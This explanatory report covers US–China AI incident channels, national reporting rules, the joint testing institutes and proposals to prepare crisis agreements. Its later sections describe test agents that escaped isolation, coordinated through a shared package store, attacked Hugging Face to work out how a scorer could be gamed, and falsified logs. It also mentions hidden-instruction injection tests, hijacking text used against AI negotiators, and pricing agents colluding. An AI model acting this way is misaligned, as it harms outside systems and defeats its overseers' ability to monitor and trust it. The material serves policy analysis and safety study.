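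Both governments published the result on 26 September, after President Xi's state visit to Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House text, which announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and says the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Straits Times quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's version, which is almost identical but refers to a "China-US AI Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the American wording doesn't limit the channel to the smarter-than-human systems that treaty campaigners want to ban.

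Both texts include a promise of another exchange in November. Neither defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

### What happened in November

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the next round to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and that they were creating a direct line for serious incidents. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 that cites people close to the Chinese negotiators, gave a more detailed list of topics: a shared scale for grading risks, the kinds of incident each country must report, the deadline for reporting, the information to share, and what should happen if a country fails to report.

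Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent applying the agreement first to "any military decisions" and then to any "major military operation". The second version would leave many smaller decisions to machines. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only a general remark by Xi about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

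The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that China and the United States had confirmed a session of their AI dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. By 5 December, news coverage had not confirmed whether the session took place or the governments had postponed it, and there was no published definition, staffing plan or procedure for the channel. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

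The link to trade may cause trouble. Bessent and He already talk regularly, which helped them reach agreement quickly. But their countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and a channel run by trade negotiators could stop operating during a tariff dispute. The Incidents at Sea talks lasted partly because naval officers ran them separately from their governments' other disputes.

### What companies have to report

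A government can pass on a warning only if someone has told it what happened, and with frontier AI the source is usually a company. Companies already share some information with each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models that summer and published the results. This sharing helps engineers fix flaws that several models have in common, but it doesn't alert governments, and all six Forum members were American.

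Legal duties to report are newer and vary a good deal.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm, for example to health | 15 days |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
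| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | "Safety incident" | 72 hours |

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code sets the deadlines. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers.

Under California's law, which has applied since January 2026, companies report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law defines these incidents narrowly. Stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control count only if somebody is killed or injured. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that quietly entered a foreign health database and hurt nobody might well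 fall outside this definition.

These laws let officials learn from incidents and punish companies that hide them, but they are much too slow to stop a crisis that develops in one evening. China's general cybersecurity rules are faster. Since November 2025 they have required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within an hour. But those reports come mostly from victims of intrusions, who may not know that an AI system on another continent was responsible.

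### One incident, step by step

Suppose an American company is testing a group of AI agents at 2 a.m. in San Francisco. Some of them escape the test environment and enter the computers of a hospital group in Wuhan, where it is early evening. The hospitals lose access to patient records and start turning ambulances away. Chinese security staff trace the intrusion to servers in the United States.

The company has to notice the incident and tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Even California's 24-hour deadline would be too long in this case. The company should call within an hour or so, while it still knows very little, and its lawyers will object if that call amounts to a confession. American aviation partly addresses this problem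 by giving pilots limited protection from penalties when they promptly report their own mistakes. An AI law could similarly separate the first alert from the later inquiry into who was at fault.

Officials then need a threshold for telling the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. The Wuhan incident meets both tests, while the Australian one would meet only Triolo's. A low threshold could give both desks too many trivial alerts, but with a high one officials would hardly ever use the channel and might handle it badly when they did. A reasonable compromise is to report any intrusion that crosses the border and either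 affects an essential service or is still going on.

A crisis channel has to be staffed. The American duty officer needs permission to send a first alert without waiting for a cabinet meeting, and a technical colleague who can read the company's logs. Triolo suggests such staff could work in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators. For an incident that touches nuclear command systems, Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says communication should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

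The Chinese desk must also know that the message is real. AI can imitate an official's voice, so an ordinary telephone call is weak evidence. The two desks could use a dedicated encrypted line, with codes exchanged in person beforehand, and test the line daily as the hotline operators did. The line should also be separate from any network the escaped agents might have entered.

The American message then gives the time of the escape, the internet addresses the agents are using and the way to cut them off. It leaves out how the model works and what the company was testing. The hospital needs to know which software flaw the agents exploited to keep them out, but disclosing it could expose any American hospitals that have the same flaw. Disclosure would usually still be sensible, since Chinese investigators could probably find the flaw in their own records, and American officials could warn their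 own hospitals at the same time. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Finally, both sides need to know what happens after an alert. The Chinese desk might acknowledge it within half an hour, pass the addresses to the hospital and ask the country's cyber forces to hold back for a day if the intrusion stops. The company would shut down its agents, and a fuller report would follow within the week. EconoTimes notes that the governments' public statements contain nothing about this stage. Without agreed next steps, Beijing would have an accurate warning but no agreed reason to wait.

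### Warnings that are faked, withheld or exploited

A government that had launched a real attack could use the channel to call it an accident. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that Chinese officials initially put the chance of a deliberate attack at 60 per cent. They think the Americans would send a warning in 90 per cent of real accidents, and would send a false one in half of all deliberate attacks. When a warning arrives, the chance of an attack falls only to about 45 per cent:

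(0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.45

Now suppose the message contains instructions that visibly stop the intrusion, and that an attacker would give up its access this way only one time in ten. The chance of an attack then drops to about 14 per cent. Words alone are weak evidence, so a useful channel has to carry information that the recipient can check and that an attacker would not want to give away.

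With the same numbers, hearing no warning raises the Chinese officials' estimate of an attack from 60 to about 88 per cent, because they expect to be told about most accidents. But the American government may be silent only because the company hasn't noticed anything. The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. A channel that both sides trust could therefore make a misunderstanding more likely if domestic reporting is poor. This is a strong reason to build the reporting system first, or at least to tell the other side how much it is likely to catch.

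Governments also withhold warnings on purpose. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986 until monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. A duty to notify works best when the other side is likely to find out anyway, because hiding an accident then brings little benefit and much distrust. A channel for reporting intrusions, which leave traces on the victim's computers, is therefore more promising than one for reporting a dangerous model that misbehaves inside a company's own building, where no foreigner would see it.

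The fear of espionage has some basis. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required technology suppliers to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours. Microsoft suggested in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that this requirement had probably helped lead Chinese state hackers to use more undisclosed flaws. American officials would reasonably hesitate to send such a government technical details regularly, and Chinese officials have similar reasons to distrust American intelligence agencies. Even the questions one side asks after an alert can reveal which systems it considers vital.

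Limiting the channel to serious incidents that affect the recipient reduces the problem, since the recipient already has much of the evidence. Routine exchanges about testing are riskier, because they may show how close a company is to a new capability. Chan expects cooperation to start with sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would begin even more modestly, with a conversation about which risks each government sees and what it can do about them at home.

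## The case for building institutions step by step

Two governments need shared evidence and people who can test AI systems to compare the risks they see. Supporters of gradual institution-building think both must be in place before hard limits are possible. Two countries could sign the conditional treaty described earlier and still be unable to apply it, because their AI safety institutes might test the same model and reach different verdicts. Scientists and officials can work on that problem now, without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree on limits.

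Camelli and de Mooij (2026) want the United Nations to lead this work. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they propose that governments use the first two UN dialogues on AI to prepare a single framework document with six annexes, starting with a common way to evaluate frontier models. Several of the bodies their plan relies on already exist.

| Body | Who belongs | What it can do | What it has produced |
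|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with advisers from about 30 countries | Review evidence | Full reports in 2025 and 2026 |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all UN regions | Review evidence | First report, July 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Discuss, but not draft treaties | First session, July 2026 |
| AI summits | Governments and companies the host invites | Issue voluntary declarations | Four summits since 2023 |
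| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one of which has ratified | Create legal duties, once in force | Nothing yet |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Develop and compare tests | Three joint tests and a guidance document |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories, led by China | Help members build AI capacity | A founding agreement |

### Reports on the evidence

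The International AI Safety Report came out of the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British government provides the secretariat. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers. The second edition followed in February 2026. The experts sort risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic effects, and leave policy to governments.

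The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in August 2025 and gave it a three-year term. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) that the panel found the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The panel also found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, and that methods for controlling these agents lag behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

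Shared facts could matter a lot, since two governments that disagree widely about how bad a disaster would be may race even when one of them would rather not. But the comparison many supporters make with climate science is not encouraging. According to *International AI Institutions*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) followed nearly two decades of multilateral assessments, and researchers agree less about some AI risks than climate scientists do about warming. Companies also hold much of the data. The two reports describe similar risks, but they are not fully independent, because Bengio helps lead both.

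### Summits and the UN dialogue

At Bletchley Park, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and a group of governments agreed to connect their safety institutes. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement in Paris in February 2025. India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi a year later. The name changed from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Action Summit" in Paris and "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi, as the agenda shifted towards investment and access. Each host largely chooses the agenda, so a promise made at one summit can drop off it by the next.

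The Global Dialogue has a firmer legal basis and fewer resources. The General Assembly set it up as a forum that does not negotiate treaties, and Camelli and de Mooij note that the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and existing staff. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the current mandate ends with that session.

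Before the Geneva meeting, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Limits on frontier AI may be hard to reach through this forum because its members mainly came to build their own capacity.

### A convention waiting for ratifications

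The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024, after about two years of negotiation. Parties promise to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified the convention, in May.

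The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU, which isn't a member state, has ratified it, so four more parties must do so. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification. If that came in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) describes the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation for the delay. Governments gain a good reputation by signing, and signing alone doesn't force them to rewrite their laws, though it does oblige them not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification requires parliamentary votes and legal checks, and it would create a conference of the parties that could interpret the text in ways governments dislike.

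The convention would do little about frontier AI even if it were in force. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects its exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit its effect. Companies build frontier AI, so much depends on how each party chooses to deal with them. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's obligations to companies, while Ukraine has reserved the right to take "other appropriate measures".

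### The network of testing institutes

The most practical work happens among the AI safety institutes. Ten of them formed a network in San Francisco in November 2024: those of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the title. Britain is coordinating the network in 2026.

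The network cannot give orders to companies or its own members, and the members' resources differ widely. Britain put an initial £100 million into what became its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Canada promised C$50 million over five years, and the US Congress gave the American institute $10 million for 2024.

The United States is still a member through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. But in June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate voluntary scheme, under which developers give the government up to 30 days' early access. The Treasury and two security agencies lead it, and the Center's parent agency only advises. Tanner and colleagues think it is unclear whether the two arrangements will connect. If they don't, the Center may have less information to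 share with its partners than other parts of the US government have.

In February 2026 the members published their agreement that testers should state what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty, and test in different languages, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They had not settled how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, or how to test a whole product rather than just the model inside it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members completed their first best-practice guidance around a meeting in Seoul later that year. The guidance covers how to measure, but each government still has to decide how much risk is too much.

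### One joint test in detail

The first joint test, in 2024, was a pilot, and the second compared safeguards in ten languages. The third was the largest, and its results came out in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine of the ten members tested AI agents. The United States did not take part, although the testers used an American version of one set of tasks.

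Singapore led the first half, on fraud and leaks of private information. The 156 tasks came mostly from public collections but included ten new fraud tasks from Kenya. The testers translated the tasks into eight languages besides English and gave them to two unnamed models, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller one with open weights (Model B). The agents used simulated tools, so nobody could lose real money.

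Some tasks asked for something plainly harmful, and an agent passed only by refusing. Others were innocent requests, such as reading a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent failed if it obeyed the instruction or refused the innocent request. A third group of tasks was innocent but risky. In one, the user asked the agent to post messages from a file, and one of the messages contained a password. Two other AI models and staff from the institutes then graded the agents' work.

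| Language | Model A passed | Model B passed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Average of all nine | 46% | 23% |

Model A did better in English than in French, and Model B did the opposite. Model A's English baseline also differed slightly between chapters, at 60 per cent in the French team's and 57 per cent in the Canadian team's.

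The Canadian team found that agents were less likely to obey a hidden instruction in Farsi than in English. After reading the transcripts, the team concluded that the agents were worse at using the Farsi tools, and predicted that they would become less safe as their Farsi improved. A regulator who saw only the scores could wrongly conclude that the agents were safer in Farsi.

The AI graders were unreliable. One disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. They were worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and usually too lenient. In one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. But in Mandarin, both were stricter than the humans.

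Britain led the second half, on hacking. The British, Australian and EU institutes gave two other models 119 puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice computer to find a hidden piece of text. They changed one setting at a time and ran each puzzle ten times. Most changes had little effect on the results, and doubling the amount of text a model could process led to almost no extra successes. More randomness in the output made one model do worse, but it is Model E in the detailed results and Model F in the summary. Faults in the practice computers affected 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the models failed, so the models may have been more capable than their results suggest.

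These numbers are too unreliable to rank models. In the first half, each model had one run per language, and a gap of two percentage points meant about three tasks. Some agents also noticed that the situation was not real. Seah and colleagues say they aimed to improve methods, and they learned a good deal about what can go wrong. Before two governments could trust a verdict on a dangerous model, they would have to agree on translations, settings, graders and what counts as a pass. It is much better to learn this from tests that simulate fraud than during a dispute over whether a company must stop training.

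The members did not all learn the same things. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya progressed from grading answers to writing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. There is no record of Canada running one either, so a lack of money does not fully explain the difference. Adan and colleagues counted three published exercises as of November 2026, 16 months after the last one was published.

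### Seven kinds of institution

For each of its seven models, *International AI Institutions* gives existing examples and the objections critics have raised.

| Model | Existing example | A common objection |
|---|---|---|
| Build scientific consensus | IPCC | The science of AI risk is too unsettled |
| Build political consensus and set norms | G7, UN climate conferences | Large groups agree only on weak statements |
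| Coordinate policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Standards may fall behind the technology |
| Enforce standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Governments would not accept such close oversight |
| Stabilise and respond to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | Help may come too late |
| Conduct joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | It could draw safety researchers away from companies |
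| Distribute benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | It could spread dangerous technology |

Today's AI bodies mostly fit the first three rows. The enforcement row contains only proposals, and the US–China incident channel, which would belong in the fifth row, isn't working yet. Gradualists expect evidence and common standards to make enforcement possible later. Whether small agreements usually grow this way is a historical question, but even those that do can grow slowly. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, gave it its first safeguards document in 1961, and greatly strengthened its inspection powers only in 1997. If AI agents' abilities keep doubling every four to seven months, they would double seven to twelve times in four years, the time the IAEA took to get that first document.

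Combining institutional models might speed up the process. The IAEA both promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, which gives poorer countries a reason to accept inspectors. An AI body could offer access to computing power or advanced models in return for following safety rules. Since most governments at the UN prioritize building AI capacity, this bargain is more likely to succeed there than safety rules alone, though it could also spread dangerous systems more widely.

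### One central body or many

Camelli and de Mooij count 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide as of November 2025, and 118 countries that had no part in the international ones. They argue that only the UN can speak for everyone, and that work on climate and migration advanced when governments gathered scattered efforts into one framework. A central body would also make it harder for states to pick whichever rules are weakest, and it would help small countries, which could not staff dozens of separate meetings.

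The opposing case is that smaller clubs move faster because their members already agree on more. A body that needs everyone's consent may settle for the weakest terms all members will accept, and if it deadlocks, all of its work stalls. *International AI Institutions* also cites research by von Ingersleben showing that American and Chinese engineers readily work together on technical standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. Several narrow technical bodies might therefore achieve more than one broad political body.

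One danger of having many bodies is that they could harden into rival blocs. China's premier proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. China presents it as a partner for countries that want their own AI industry. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion in July 2026 at which policy specialists noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed. The specialists said the organization was more about optics than clear commitments. Some also worried about its effect alongside Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains that had 24 signatories by June.

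For the risks of frontier AI, which countries belong to an institution matters more than how it is structured. The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. China does not belong to the testing network, the United States has not joined China's organisation, and the UN forum that includes both is not allowed to negotiate. A small technical group in which American and Chinese institutes ran the same tests would fill this gap, and it could report to the UN without waiting for 193 governments to agree.

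### Paperwork or preparation

Critics say these bodies record what governments disagree about and use up the attention of the few officials who understand the subject. They can point to the summer of 2026, when a G7 summit attended by AI executives, the UN dialogue, two further UN meetings on technology and China's World AI Conference all took place within about six weeks. Some of the specialists at the July discussion called the UN dialogue abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues. A new institute or declaration also lets a minister claim to have acted, which can reduce the pressure on governments to do something harder.

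Supporters reply that the bodies leave behind staff, methods and trust that governments can use later. The evidence for staff and methods is fairly good. About 70 people contributed to the third joint test. The EU's AI Office was one of the three institutes that ran the hacking puzzles, and what its testers learned can now directly inform enforcement of the AI Act. Trained staff would also be valuable in a crisis, whatever emergency powers governments gave them.

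The reports may also have had some influence across the political divide. According to the July discussion, the International AI Safety Report's three categories of risk now appear in Chinese AI law. Using the same terms is much less than agreeing on limits, but it makes later negotiations easier to start.

The reply to the critics is weakest on trust, because the institutes that test together mostly belong to countries that were already friendly. They have also avoided the hardest cases. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, which required more trust between governments than any of the network's three exercises. Repeating such tests with more members, and eventually with a Chinese institute, would answer the critics better than publishing another guidance document.

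## The case for preparing agreements now and waiting for a crisis

Shared tests and reports give officials skills they can use later, but they don't give governments a new reason to accept limits, whereas a crisis might. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 paper for the London research institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that binding coordination on frontier AI is close to impossible under present politics. They suggest that a serious AI crisis could briefly make it possible. Governments would then use whatever texts and institutions already existed, so the paper argues for preparing these now. Wilkinson and colleagues call this approach second-best, and they don't wish for a crisis.

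They expect deadlock partly because the United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, and so has little reason to accept foreign constraints. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training methods. Many smaller countries worry more about losing access to AI than about its dangers. Governments also disagree about basic facts, and regulators are far behind the companies they would have to check. Britain started its safety institute with £100 million, which is less than the major AI laboratories spend in a week.

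The paper leaves room for cooperation on narrow subjects, and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 fits that exception.

### Three crises and what they produced

Political scientists call a rare, highly visible shock a "focusing event". It gives leaders less time to decide and makes it harder for opponents to block action. Wilkinson and colleagues compare three such events.

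During the 2007–08 financial crisis, banks failed and credit froze in every major economy at about the same time. Regulators understood how the trouble spread from bank to bank, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on Basel III, a stricter set of rules for bank capital. The rules also affected poorer countries, which had little say in them.

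In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It locked files at more than a third of Britain's National Health Service trusts. A researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response, and the government later centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. Little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction.

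COVID-19 caused far more harm than either, with an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths, but it led to no strong international system for the next pandemic. The World Health Organization could not enforce anything. Governments fought over where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and often distrusted experts.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules when its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers equally, and it falls in a field with respected experts and working institutions. This is plausible, but three cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most. WannaCry is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the paper credits the attack with helping to clarify international norms on cyberattacks, but a UN expert group had written those norms by 2015, two years before the attack.

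A better example is the Chernobyl disaster, which the paper mentions only briefly. In 1984 and 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents and helping the countries affected. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and five months later governments adopted two binding conventions that drew on those guidelines. They did not adopt a convention on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994, and it carried no penalties. The prepared texts helped governments move fast, but in the first few months they agreed to warn and help each other, which is much easier than accepting limits.

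### What to have ready

The plan centres on a set of "off-the-shelf" agreements. Drafters would settle the scope, main duties and technical terms in advance and put the rest in separate modules, so that governments could pick those that matched the crisis. Officials can do this work without promising to sign anything, which makes it easier to start.

Wilkinson and colleagues point to the Kigali Amendment of 2016, under which governments agreed to phase down a group of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft had existed for years before enough countries were willing to agree. The example shows the value of having a text ready, but the countries that adopted it weren't responding to a crisis, so it supports drafting agreements early more than it supports waiting for a crisis to adopt them.

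The other preparations are meant to let officials act in the first hours or days. Crossing an agreed "red line" would trigger emergency powers, such as the power to demand data from a company or temporarily restrict an AI system, subject to court review. Safety institutes would get a formal role in emergencies and send experts across borders. Developers would build in circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when it starts to produce something dangerous, and kill switches, which shut it down. Leaders would have back-channels and rehearse with simulated crises.

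Little of this was in place by early December 2026.

| Preparation | Progress |
|---|---|
| Treaty text | Researchers have published drafts, including MIRI's |
| Agreed triggers | 22 national leaders asked for capability thresholds in September but did not define them |
| Institutes with emergency powers | The network of testing institutes cannot give orders |
| Power to shut systems down | A US bill is in committee |
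| Back-channel | The United States and China have agreed on one but published no procedure for using it |

### A request from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the tools and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They mainly worry that AI systems will soon do most of the work of designing their successors, and that progress will then become too fast for anyone to control.

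The statement doesn't call for a slowdown now, which helped the organisers attract people who disagree about how bad things are. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of slowing down later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By the next day, 1,224 people had signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). On the first evening, the signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

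Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement understated the danger, and he doubted that stronger security and oversight would hold back machines that can improve themselves. This matters for anyone drafting an agreement, because a tool that can only slow development by 20 per cent may be useless if governments find they need to stop development.

### Using AI to reach agreements

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) propose that some of these tools should be AI systems. A forecasting system with a good record could give rival governments a shared estimate of a danger. A negotiating system could search many possible bargains and take account of each side's secrets without revealing them. An AI inspector could read a company's confidential records and report to a rival only whether the company had kept its promises,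 if verification researchers can make the inspector trustworthy.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue for starting early because a small head start could decide whether a dangerous capability or the tool for managing it arrives first, if both are due at around the same time. Companies will build most useful tools eventually, but those with few paying customers could come months or years late. A single team can collect training data or design tests of negotiating skill without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require wide agreement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think roughly 30 per cent of people who work on existential risks should already focus on speeding up helpful AI applications, including coordination tools.

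Some experimental evidence suggests that AI can help people agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Small groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Each member wrote an opinion, a language model drafted possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

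The advantage is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't show that AI can outdo a professional diplomat. The groups also had no secrets to protect, and nobody had to carry out what they agreed.

Negotiation is closer to what governments do. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for AI negotiators and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the resulting agents. Warm agents generally did better, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share of the gains. Some participants used text designed to hijack the other side's agent. A government would have to assume that a rival's intelligence service would try the same.

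The same tools can help people agree on things that harm everyone else. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had AI agents set prices for competing firms. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help a small clique seize and keep power, and that tools for making unbreakable commitments could lead to a race to make credible threats. A system that lets two AI companies secretly confirm that they have both slowed down could also help them fix prices. One partial safeguard is to publish the existence and terms of every deal while keeping the evidence confidential.

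### The break-in of July 2026

The theory got a partial test last summer. On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve some hidden text. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some of those with impossible exercises found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days.

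They soon worked out how to generate the hidden text without doing the exercises, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. Nolan reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

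Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from another organisation spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems that were often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. The outline of what happened is still well documented, because the investigators had the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning.

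### What politicians did next

Two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, responded within two days by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing. The July break-in began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the crisis that prompted it.

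*Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a second bipartisan bill, on security standards for AI agents, followed in September. That month, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws issued a statement urging the companies to coordinate their pace (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Neither House bill had become law by early December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the November elections as "essentially shut" by then.

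The White House moved faster because it asked for less. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Under the accord, companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being "morally bound", according to Krishnan's (2026) *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

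It would be easy to credit the break-in with everything that happened in those months, but several of the responses had started earlier.

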